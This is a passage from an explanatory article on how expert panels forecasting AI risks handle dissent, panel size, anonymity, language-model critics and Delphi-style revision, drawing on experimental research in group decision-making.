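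Real disagreement and an appointed critic may also work well together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. The tendency weakened in groups whose members started with different preferences and also appointed a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gives people who already disagree a reason to say so, though the experiment did not test this.

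The Church eventually tried authentic dissent. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. By the article's account, the Church heard his full critique and decided it was irrelevant, and the outcome did not change. The author suspects that the critique led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but nobody can check what the Church would have done without him.

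### When no real dissenter is available

An appointed critic can still slow a group down. The unanimous groups in the pilot experiment failed mostly because they stopped before they had mentioned much of what they knew. A critic with no view of their own can ask each member for one fact that counts against the draft, or ask who has worked in a laboratory and whether step three looked realistic to them. Such questions draw out facts that only one member knows, and the critic does not have to persuade anyone. This is an inference from how real disagreement helped, and the experiments on devil's advocates did not test it.

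The critic can also bring in a real opponent's argument. If everyone on a team expects advanced AI to escape human control, the critic can summarise what a well-informed sceptic has written, ask the sceptic whether the summary is fair, and present it to the team. A member who finds a gap in the argument can then send the sceptic a question. A made-up objection is usually weaker because its author has never had to defend it against anyone who disagreed.

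Two precautions follow from the experiments. The critic should give a private, honest estimate like everyone else, not the assigned position. If five members estimate 10 per cent and the sixth, who has been arguing for 60, writes down 60, the average rises to 18 per cent even though nobody believes 60. Organisers should also avoid treating a forecast as sounder because it survived a devil's advocate. In the injury case, arguing with a devil's advocate left people with more reasons for what they already thought, and their confidence may have grown without any improvement in their judgement.

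A premortem, in which everyone imagines that the forecast has failed and explains why, spreads the critic's job across the whole panel.

### Panel size and separate groups

A larger panel is more likely to include someone with the missing fact, but it also gives each member more to read and less time to speak. Guides to the Delphi method recommend anywhere from 5 to 60 members, with little evidence for any of these figures. Bolger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on panel size. One compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 and found that accuracy fell slightly with size while confidence rose. The other ran only one group of each size and found no pattern. Bolger and colleagues calculate that properly comparing even two sizes, five and nine members, would need 840 people.

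The researchers avoided that cost by simulating the groups. Thirty people answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events and gave reasons, and the researchers reused these responses as the opinions of imaginary panel members. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, each as a member of a panel of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19. They gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence, saw the other members' answers and reasons, and could then change their minds. On every panel, two thirds of the opinions they saw contradicted their own. Half of the participants saw three different reasons from each side, and the other half saw one reason from each side, reworded each time.

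People became less likely to change their answer as panels grew from 7 members to 10, then more likely again between 13 and 19. Bolger and colleagues suggest that people weigh individual arguments in a small panel, lose track of them in a medium-sized one and start following the majority in a large one, but they did not test this explanation. The effect was small, since people changed at most just over one answer in ten. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, while those who began with little confidence did not.

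Neither panel size nor variety of reasons had any effect on accuracy. Changes from wrong to right roughly balanced changes from right to wrong, though on one question changes for the worse were far more common. An organiser who judged panels by how many people changed their minds would have favoured some sizes, even though no size produced more accurate forecasts. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they answered yes-or-no questions, so they could not move slightly towards the majority. Experts who estimate probabilities might shift more, so panel size may still matter for them.

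Organisers can also split a large panel into small groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Even the combined answers of four groups, or twenty people, were more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

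The cascade model from the previous section shows one thing that separation achieves. When 25 members speak in turn, each with a private test that is right two times in three, the line ends up wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Now divide them into five rooms of five, and let the members of each room speak in turn. A room goes wrong in any of these cases:

- The first two speakers' tests are both wrong, which has a chance of 1/9.
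- The first two split and the next two are both wrong, which has a chance of 4/9 × 1/9.
- Both pairs split and the fifth speaker's test is wrong, which has a chance of 4/9 × 4/9 × 1/3.

These add up to about 23 per cent, so a small room is slightly less reliable than the long line. But one room's mistake does not spread to the others, so the majority verdict of the five rooms is wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. Private answers from all 25 members would lower that to about 4 per cent. However, speakers in the model cannot explain their answers, whereas talking helped the groups that Navajas and colleagues studied, whose members could.

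Small groups do well on general knowledge questions because one member may remember the answer or know a good way to work it out. Nobody in a group of five can remember the answer to a question about AI risk in 2030, so they may gain less from talking. Small groups also spread rare expertise thinly. If a panel of 25 with one virologist splits into groups of five, four groups will discuss engineered pandemics without a virologist. The organiser could give every group the same virology briefing, but any error in it would then reach all of them.

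### Disputes about the task and disputes between people

Research on teams separates task conflict, which is disagreement about the work itself, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. "Passing a written virology exam doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work" is an example of task conflict, while "You biologists always wave these risks away" is relationship conflict. Textbooks long taught that some task conflict was good for teams and relationship conflict was bad. The case for task conflict, as De Dreu and Weingart set it out, is that disputes make people confront the issues and see other points of view, and that a team without disputes may never notice what it is doing badly.

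Their meta-analysis did not support the textbooks. Task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse team performance and lower satisfaction. The negative association with performance was stronger for complex work such as decision-making than for routine production. Task conflict did less harm in studies where it rarely occurred alongside relationship conflict.

Nine years later, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. This larger analysis did not find the strong negative link between task conflict and performance that the earlier one had. The link was more positive among top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality, and where task disputes did not come with personal ones. Relationship conflict remained harmful. Most of this research is correlational, so some teams may have argued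 because they were already doing badly.

The pilot experiment, in which groups that disagreed did much better, may differ from these findings because the students were strangers who met for less than an hour and had nothing to lose if their candidate was rejected. Colleagues who have argued about the same AI scenario for months may take criticism of it personally. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that real dissent in established groups makes discussions longer, weakens members' attachment to the group and leads some to withdraw from the work. They suggest that a sense of shared identity can offset these effects if it includes the belief that differing opinions lead to better decisions.

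Personal disputes are a particular danger between people who worry about AI and people who don't, since each side may suspect the other's motives. A facilitator can often turn a personal remark into a question about the forecast. In reply to the complaint about biologists, the facilitator might ask which step of the scenario the biologists think is impossible and what result would show that it is possible. If nobody can restate the complaint as a claim about the scenario, the panel loses nothing by dropping it.

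### Language models as critics

A language model can play devil's advocate at every meeting without the social risk a person would face. Córdova and colleagues built this role into the assistant that helped groups of three with their hiring task. A program checked the chat every ten seconds. If it found a new message, it called OpenAI's GPT-5 to score the assistant's three options (summarise, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate) from 0 to 100. The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. If the highest score exceeded 70, a second call wrote the assistant's message, unless someone had posted again in the meantime. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could challenge a hasty decision but couldn't give the group the answer.

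In one version the model wrote to each member privately, and in another it addressed the whole group. Both raised the success rate equally. Groups that shared one assistant also brought out more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 for unaided groups. Both versions led to about 60 per cent more messages of agreement. Although the model acted as a critic, members still needed to agree, because they earned a bonus only if all three chose the right candidate.

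These results cannot show how much the criticism contributed, because nearly all participants received a summary and most received a devil's advocate message. The summaries may account for most of the effect, since members had to keep track of thirty ratings. In Alsobay and colleagues' harder city task, a human facilitator did not significantly improve decisions, but the facilitators were meant to draw out information, not to argue.

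*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a model that served only as devil's advocate in discussions where one member had junior status. One junior member said the model had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Juniors also reported slightly more psychological safety, or feeling safe to speak up, but the increase could be due to chance. Another participant tended to ignore the model as the discussion went on. That fits the finding about human advocates, since everyone knows the model is playing a part.

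In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested models as critics in a more clearly hierarchical setting. They put 96 people in 24 groups, each with three randomly chosen "seniors" and one "junior", to discuss decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. After every eight messages, a model challenged the majority's view, usually with a question. This improved the atmosphere and participants' satisfaction. Lee and colleagues measured engagement, psychological safety, satisfaction and workload, so the experiment does not show whether the groups made better decisions.

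A model may therefore contribute most by making it easier for people to object. Once the model has generated an objection to a forecast, a junior analyst who shares the doubt can defend the objection sincerely, which takes less courage than raising it first.

Using a model as the critic creates a further problem when the panel's subject is AI, because the model's output about the risks depends on its training. It may omit the same dangers that the company that built it overlooks, or repeat the arguments that appear most often online. If five separate groups use the same model, they may all hear the same few objections and make the same mistakes, which defeats the purpose of separating them. A model that only asks questions, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, poses less of this risk than one that supplies facts and estimates.

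Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which the junior could write to the model privately, and the model reworded the message and posted it as its own. The model kept posting its own challenges too, so that the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior or whether the junior disagreed at all. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer than the model's challenges alone. Juniors did take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. One plausible reason is that a junior whose objection appears under the model's name gets no credit for it, cannot openly defend it, and has to watch the seniors dismiss it as something a computer said.

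## What anonymity changes

Experiments since the late 1980s have found that people criticise more under some kinds of anonymity, but there is little sign that their groups make better decisions. The increase in criticism partly supports panel organisers' usual assumption that members who fear a senior colleague's reaction will write down their objections if nobody can tell whose they are. Organisers also usually expect anonymity to make junior members feel safer, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment it made them feel less safe.

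### Who cannot see the names

In the Delphi method, members do not know who gave which estimate, but the facilitator usually does and can ask a member to explain an odd figure. This anonymity protects members from each other as long as they trust the facilitator.

If an AI company asks its staff how dangerous its next model is, an engineer may worry less about colleagues than about the managers who collect the answers. Hiding names from the organisers removes that worry, but the organisers then can't check anyone's expertise, notice that one person has answered twice, or tell who has changed their mind between rounds. If each member invents a code name and uses it in every round, the organisers can still compare that member's first and last estimates.

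In a third arrangement, people sit in the same room and type comments that appear on a shared screen without names. Everyone knows who is present but not who wrote which comment. Much of the early research used this kind of meeting software, known as a group decision support system.

### Named and unnamed critics

*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990) compared groups whose comments carried the writer's name with groups whose comments did not. Members of the anonymous groups wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to build on ideas that others had proposed.

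In the same year, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, in *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, planted a member in each group who typed either supportive or critical comments. Some groups of each type worked anonymously and others used their names. Anonymous groups with a critical plant produced the most comments and the most original solutions. Named groups with a supportive plant produced the fewest, yet they were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective, so an organiser who relied on participants' feedback would have picked the least productive arrangement.

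The average quality and average rarity of the solutions were the same in all four conditions. A longer list of equally good ideas is still useful to a panel that wants to know every way a safeguard might fail, because one overlooked way can matter more than the average of the rest. It is less useful to a panel that has to agree on a single probability.

### Twelve experiments combined

In *Social processes and group decision making* (2000), Postmes and Lea combined 12 experiments on anonymity in decision support systems, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. They expressed each result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r means that anonymous groups had more of whatever the researchers measured, and a negative r means they had less. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

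| Measure | Experiments | Groups | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical remarks | 6 | 160 | 0.51 |
| All remarks | 9 | 197 | 0.17 |
| Original solutions | 10 | 298 | 0.12 (could be chance) |
| Decision quality | 8 | 220 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Members' satisfaction | 7 | 223 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | 3 | 65 | −0.28 |

If the scores follow a bell curve and there are equal numbers of anonymous and named groups, an r of 0.51 means that about 88 per cent of anonymous groups make more critical remarks than the average named group. An r of −0.02 means that about 48 per cent of anonymous groups make better decisions than the average named group, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The uncertainty range for that r is −0.14 to 0.12, and even at 0.12 only about 60 per cent of anonymous groups would decide better than the average named group.

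The result was surprising because earlier reviews had found that decision support systems improved decisions, and designers had credited anonymity for this. Postmes and Lea suggest that the benefit came from other features, such as letting everybody type at once instead of waiting for a turn, or taking the group through its task in steps.

Two of the 12 experiments, both by Jessup, tested anonymity from the organisers. The experimenters recorded the telephone numbers and personal details of some participants but not others. This made almost no difference to how much the groups wrote, how many solutions they found or how good their suggestions were, with every r between −0.03 and 0.09. However, the participants were business students with little reason to fear the experimenters, unlike staff whose own managers read their answers.

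### Seeing the other members

The effect on criticism varied widely between experiments. To explain this, Postmes and Lea divided the results by whether members of the named groups could see each other or had met beforehand. Their table and conclusion both support a stronger effect in groups whose members could see each other or had met, although one sentence mistakenly attributes the strong effect to groups that knew each other only by the names on their messages. Weighting the table's figures by the number of groups gives an average r of 0.68 for the four results where members could see each other, and 0.19 for the three where they could not.

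The average is low largely because of one result, an r of −0.65 from an experiment by Jessup and Tansik. The other two results average about 0.32. But that experiment is also the best evidence that seeing people matters, because it varied both anonymity and distance. Anonymous members were more critical than named ones when they sat close together, but less critical when they were dispersed and could not see each other.

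Hiding names may therefore increase criticism less in an online panel whose members never meet than these averages suggest. One possible reason is that people already feel fairly safe criticising someone under their own names when that person isn't in the room, so anonymity removes less fear.

None of the experimenters examined what the critical remarks were about. Postmes and Lea suspect that many were complaints about the software, because in the three experiments that measured both, groups that made more critical remarks also rated the system as less effective. The correlation was −0.97, though three experiments are too few to establish much. The largest effect, an r of 0.79, came from an experiment that counted remarks critical of the minority's view. Anonymity also protects members of the majority, so some of the extra criticism may have been aimed at the people anonymity was supposed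 to protect.

These experiments are a poor match for a panel on AI risk. Most groups were new, most participants were students, and sessions generally lasted no more than 30 or 40 minutes. People who will never meet again have little reason to hold back, so anonymity may matter more among colleagues who depend on each other for references and promotions. The experimenters judged the quality of ideas and decisions, not the accuracy of forecasts. Members who made more critical remarks may also not have given reasons for them.

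### Objections that carry less weight

One of the 12 experiments measured separately whether members voiced objections and whether the objections changed anyone's mind. In *The Eyes Have It*, McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997) gave groups an investment decision with a hidden profile. Groups met face to face, typed under their names, or typed anonymously. Members who held a minority opinion argued for it most often when they were anonymous, but their arguments had the most influence, on both private opinions and the group's decision, when the group met face to face.

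Anonymous arguments may lose influence partly because readers trust them less. In *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility*, Rains (2007) tested two rival predictions about how people treat anonymous members of an electronic meeting, and the results favoured the one in which readers discount a source they cannot identify. But *Effects of Anonymity on Comment Persuasiveness in Wikipedia* cites research in which people reacted more positively to anonymous feedback than to feedback from a peer or an authority.

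It is sometimes reasonable to give a comment less weight because of who wrote it. Suppose an anonymous panel member writes that making a pathogen takes years of laboratory practice, which no AI system can supply. The comment deserves a lot of weight if its author has spent ten years growing viruses and very little if its author read it last week. Readers can't tell which, and they can't ask how the author knows. A careless claim also can't damage the author's reputation. A facilitator who knows the names can reduce these problems by adding a short description, such as "has worked in a virology laboratory", and by passing questions back to the author. On a panel with only one virologist, though, the description identifies the author.

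Anonymous members also have fewer ways to persuade each other. *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) compared anonymous and named groups that had to agree on a decision. The anonymous groups wrote more persuasive messages, put more effort into managing the discussion and found ways to label each other, apparently because they needed to know who was speaking. They reached consensus about as often as the named groups.

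Numbering members instead of naming them lets readers follow one person's argument through a discussion, but it may reduce the number of solutions a group produces. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues that Postmes and Lea included, the "identified" members had only a terminal number beside their comments. Groups with no labels produced more solutions, with an r of 0.37. Postmes and Lea suggest that people may hold back whenever others can tell one source from another, even without a name, but they note that the result was nearly an outlier.

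### Guessing who wrote it

Members of a small panel may not stay anonymous for long. Hayne, Pollard and Rice had noticed people at anonymous meetings using the breaks to work out who had said what. *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (2003) tested how well people could do this, using 124 MBA students already working in 32 teams of three to five. Each team typed anonymous comments for 45 minutes on topics such as monitoring employees' email. The students then tried to identify who had written each comment in a sample, leaving a blank where they were unsure.

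Students who guessed which teammate had written an anonymous comment were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for random guessing. The figure falls to 43 per cent if blanks count as wrong guesses. Jokes were the easiest comments to attribute. The length of a comment made no difference, but students who had communicated more with their teammates before the session guessed slightly better. A field study covered seven larger groups of 13 to 26 members, who had worked together for about five years on average. Only 12 per cent of their guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for random guessing.

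Wrong guesses can do as much damage as right ones. If a panel of five colleagues guessed as well as these students did, four guesses in ten would attribute an objection to the wrong person. A junior analyst might be blamed for a senior colleague's doubt about the company's safeguards, and denying it would probably help the others narrow down the author. The students competed for recognition in class, so they probably tried harder to identify authors than most panel members would. Even so, an organiser who promises anonymity to a small team should tell its members that colleagues may recognise their style or favourite arguments.

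### Anonymity can strengthen conformity

Postmes and Lea describe two opposing effects of anonymity. People who cannot see each other as individuals may think of themselves more as members of the group, and so follow its norms more closely. But anonymity also makes it harder for the group to punish anyone, so members feel freer to ignore norms they do not accept. On this account, hiding names would make it easier for a sceptic who feels like an outsider on a panel of worried forecasters to disagree, but it might draw a member who identifies with the others closer to their shared view.

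*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) combined 23 results from 13 articles, with 2,042 participants in total. Anonymity slightly increased conformity on average (r = 0.16), although individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76. Most of the effect came from experiments where participants could not see pictures or video of each other (r = 0.33). Sitting in separate rooms or knowing nothing about the others' backgrounds made almost no difference (r = 0.05 and 0.04). The average effect was also larger when participants knew a rival group existed (r = 0.22, compared with 0.10).

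The comparison with rival groups matters for a project that brings together people who are worried about AI and people who are not. Each side knows about the other, so members who write anonymously as "a sceptic" or "a worried forecaster" might defend their side's position more loyally than they would under their own names. This is only a possibility, since the experiments didn't involve forecasting, but it is a reason to leave group labels off anonymous comments.

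Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989), in *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, found a similar pattern among coworkers. Managers at a large, conservative corporation discussed a series of risky choices by computer, some under pen names and some under their real names. Those with pen names took part slightly more and slightly more equally, though these differences could be due to chance. Their final choices were significantly more conservative. Anonymity did not free them from the company's culture and may have strengthened its influence.

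Conformity can also help an organiser. In one experiment that Huang and Li describe, researchers primed groups to approach a task in a particular way. The anonymous groups then used that approach, while the groups whose members could see each other did not. If a panel starts with a norm of looking for flaws, anonymous members may follow it more closely. A norm of critical thinking has also been found to help groups solve hidden profiles, which suggests that the instructions may matter as much as the anonymity.

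### Reviewers at an AI conference

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which experts had real decisions to make. The trial randomly assigned the papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to two conditions, with 289 reviewers in each. Typically, three or four reviewers assessed a paper independently and then discussed it in a typed forum. Reviewers could see each other's names in one condition but not in the other. The meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions, saw the names in both.

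Anonymous reviewers posted about 10 per cent more than named ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The increase came almost entirely from senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers), whose average rose from 0.40 to 0.49 posts per paper. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers posted about 0.58 times per paper whether or not they were anonymous, although anonymity is supposed to help junior people speak. Perhaps senior researchers have more reputation to lose by being wrong in front of people who know them, though the trial did not test this.

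Names did affect who had influence. For papers with both junior and senior reviewers, Rastogi and colleagues checked whose first score was closest to the eventual decision. With names visible, a senior reviewer's score was closest for 50 per cent of papers and a junior's for 25 per cent, with ties making up the rest. With names hidden, the figures were 40 and 29 per cent. The trial could not show whether either set of decisions was better, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Senior reviewers' influence may reflect better judgement as well as status.

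Politeness scores that a language model gave the posts did not differ between the conditions, though critics of anonymity often predict rudeness. Reviewers who knew each other's names reported slightly more comfort in expressing their opinions, at 4.10 out of 5 compared with 3.85, but the gap could be due to chance, and fewer than a quarter of those asked replied. Reviewers and meta-reviewers still ranked feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important consideration for a conference's policy, and they slightly preferred hidden names. Many experts evidently believe that anonymity makes people feel safer, even though those who had it did not report feeling safer.

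### Revealing names later

If anonymity helps members raise objections and face-to-face discussion helps those objections persuade, an organiser might start with anonymity and then move to discussion. Several established methods come close to this. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) describes the RAND/UCLA method, which medical panels use to judge whether a procedure is appropriate. Between 7 and 15 members first rate the procedure alone. They then meet, see a summary of the first ratings, discuss it and vote again. Some versions of Delphi also end with a meeting in person. In the nominal group technique, members write their ideas silently and then read them out in turn, so names are hidden for only a few minutes.

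Meeting in person does not reveal who gave which estimate. A member who alone gave a very high estimate can sit through the discussion without mentioning it, and the reason behind it may never come out. Organisers can prevent this by collecting written reasons with the first estimates and sharing all of them before the discussion starts. The member who wrote a reason can then claim it and answer questions, but the group can examine the argument even if no one claims it. This sequence is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared delayed naming with permanent anonymity or with names from the start.

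A promise to publish names later can also affect what people say beforehand. The clearest evidence comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its members know each other, so anonymity hides who said what only from outsiders. In 1993 the committee decided to release transcripts of its meetings after five years, a delay it chose as a compromise. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would make the meetings "nearly unproductive".

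Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the committee's discussions before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice dissent, even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. However, *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), a London School of Economics blog post, argues that the committee's deliberations did not suffer. Another article from the school, *Greater transparency at the Fed*, reports that debate became better informed but more sterile. Both effects can have the same cause, since people who expect an audience prepare more carefully and take fewer chances.

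*Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 financial crisis, complained in an interview for a book that the tape recorder still inhibited members. He suggested releasing transcripts of the second day of each meeting, which would show how members voted, while keeping more of the earlier discussion private. He would prefer members who lean only 60–40 towards a decision to "argue as if it were 95–5", so that he hears the best case for each side.

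A panel on AI risk could publish members' final estimates under their names and their objections anonymously. Members need to know this rule before they write their first estimate, because someone who expects their name to appear beside a forecast of catastrophe may choose a less controversial number from the start.

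## When members give estimates, talk and revise

A member who writes an honest first estimate may still drop a good objection before the last round. An invented example, which follows one question through the steps of the IDEA protocol, shows where that can happen. An organiser asks five people how likely it is that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut off electricity to at least a million people for a day or more before the end of 2030. Working alone, they write 3, 5, 8, 12 and 40 per cent, which gives a median of 8 and a mean of 13.6. The person who wrote 40 once worked for an electricity company and is the only one on the panel who knows that many companies control their equipment with the same remote-access software, so one flaw could expose all of them.

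### The private first estimate

If the five had answered aloud in turn, the former electricity worker might have heard several low figures first and given a lower one too. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested how much this kind of influence harms a group's judgment. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two shapes had the larger area or which of two paintings was by Van Gogh. Some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others could not.

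The appendix to Frey and van de Rijt's paper reports how often the majority was correct on 25 laboratory questions that most people got right on their own. Across eight sessions, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 when people answered independently and 160 times when they answered in sequence. Yet individuals were right more often when they could see earlier answers. Copying a majority that is usually right helped each person, but it also let early mistakes spread.

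In a second experiment, conducted online, up to 100 people answered the same question in sequence. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never recovered from a mistaken early majority on difficult ones. Frey and van de Rijt explain this with a model. If 40 per cent of people would get a question wrong on their own, and earlier answers influence them fairly strongly, the group can either settle on the right answer almost unanimously or get stuck with only 19 per cent answering correctly.

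If most people would get a question wrong alone, a majority vote of independent answers will usually be wrong too, especially in a large group. On such questions, majorities in groups of 100 were right 9 per cent of the time when members voted independently and 30 per cent when they voted in sequence. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes led later voters to look at the question differently. The result is tentative, since groups of 15 showed no difference and the experiments included few such questions. But a panel on AI risk cannot tell beforehand whether its members' first guesses lean the wrong way. Private first estimates preserve what each member knows, but only the later discussion and revision can correct a mistake they share.

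### Seeing the median

The organiser next shows the panel its median, 8 per cent, and perhaps the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, studied this step in experiments at RAND. Groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. They then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again without talking. To test whether answering a second time was enough to improve accuracy, Dalkey had two groups answer twice with no feedback. The table shows the number of questions on which the group's median became more or less accurate in the second round.

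| What students saw before answering again | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing, a day later (1 group) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing, half an hour later (1 group) | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Feedback improved 64 per cent of the medians that changed, while thinking again without it did not help. Most of the improvements were small.

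They cannot have come simply from people moving towards the median. If everyone on the electricity panel moves halfway towards 8, the estimates become 5.5, 6.5, 8, 10 and 24. The panel looks more united, but its median is still 8. Its mean has fallen from 13.6 to 10.8, further from the estimate of the only person with unusual information. The median can move only if somebody crosses it. Dalkey found that students changed their answers more the further those answers were from the median and, to a much smaller degree, from the truth. He took the weaker effect as a sign that the group still held some information that the first estimates had not used.

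Dalkey's students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it, which helps explain why movement towards the group improved the average. But most of those who kept their answer were already near the median. The former electricity worker's estimate of 40 per cent is far above the median, and Dalkey's students were most likely to change their answers when they were far from it. Seeing only the median also gives the other four no reason to raise their estimates.

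Dalkey concluded that his groups had converged too much, because the spread of answers shrank more than the gain in accuracy justified. He suggested telling each member only where their answer ranked in the group, so that the median would not act as a target.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found even less benefit. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers but nothing for agreeing. Between attempts, students saw the group's average, everybody's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing other people's answers greatly narrowed the spread of estimates but barely changed the group's error. Students also grew more confident,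 although they had little reason to. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the group's range, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider.

Students' first estimates were less spread out on the questions where they knew others would see their answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest students may have felt uneasy about standing out. If so, a panel can lose some of its dissent before the first round is over, and before anyone writes a number, an organiser should explain exactly what the others will see.

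### Adding written reasons

The other four members could learn about the shared software from the former electricity worker's rationale, but not from a median. That is a reason to include rationales in feedback, but Dalkey's experiments did not support doing so. In one, students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group wrote down their reasons, and everyone read a summary along with the new median. Their group became no more accurate than one that saw only statistics. In another, groups that exchanged reasons over four rounds were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards.

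Dalkey noted that the students couldn't look anything up, so they had no new facts to offer, and that "piling opinion on opinion" might add little. He thought hard information might work differently. The point about remote-access software is hard information because another member can check it.

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments that followed in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties, but they did not consistently beat other structured methods. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the Delphi its inventors had in mind, so these counts are weak evidence about panels of specialists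 who exchange detailed arguments.

In an experiment the same two researchers published in 1996, people who read other members' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but when they did change, they tended to move closer to the right answer.

Bolger and Wright explain that a Delphi panel improves only if members further from the truth move more than those closer to it. Showing members the median draws in everyone far from it, right or wrong, whereas a good reason gives them some way to tell who should move. Bolger and Wright also note that people tend to give their own opinion too much weight and other people's too little, so a strong reason may still fail to persuade members who read it quickly.

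Dissent can also be lost when the facilitator summarizes members' rationales. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, the experts never meet, so the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information. Suppose the facilitator condenses five rationales into "most members doubted that an attacker could reach enough companies at once". The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the software. On a small panel, the facilitator can avoid this by sending everyone the full rationales. On a large one, the facilitator can ask members whose estimates are furthest from the median to check how the summary describes their reasons.

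### Does talking help?

After sharing their rationales, the five members could revise their estimates immediately or talk first. Older experiments suggest that they should not talk. Dalkey had two groups of five each answer ten questions by discussing them until they agreed and another ten by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people saw the group's median, revised their estimates, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before estimating again alone. The discussion improved the overall median on nine questions and worsened it on eight.

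Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell, which is closer to the work of a real panel. Graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups' forecasts were better than the other groups' on 13 and worse on two. Afterwards, every group met to agree on a figure for a few of the indicators. Seven of the nine forecasts the Delphi groups discussed got worse, while six of the nine the other groups discussed got better. Discussion may have given the other groups information that the Delphi groups had already used.

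The main evidence for discussion comes from the IDEA protocol. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it with forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef for the coming months, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef, the discharge of a river and the number of very warm days. Two of the researchers, Anca Hanea and Mark Burgman, had helped to develop the protocol. Participants followed its steps by email, with ten days for discussion. The true values for 13 questions became available over the next six months.

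Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the biggest corrections came from misunderstandings. One participant confused the number of starfish per survey tow with the percentage of coral cover and forecast 60, then changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town. Correcting these errors did not require anyone to win an argument, and taking the median of the estimates would not have revealed their causes.

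The groups' averages improved less than their members' individual estimates. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but only slightly. When a group's estimate for a question changed, it moved closer to the truth 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The groups did get better at expressing uncertainty. Their ranges were meant to contain the true value 80 per cent of the time, and the share that contained it rose from 69 to 77 per cent.

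Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that revised without feedback or discussion, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from simply reconsidering the estimates. Dalkey's students did not improve by reconsidering theirs, but they had no chance to look anything up in between, whereas the reef participants had over a week to consult monitoring data. Discussion may therefore help most when members can bring new information to the group.

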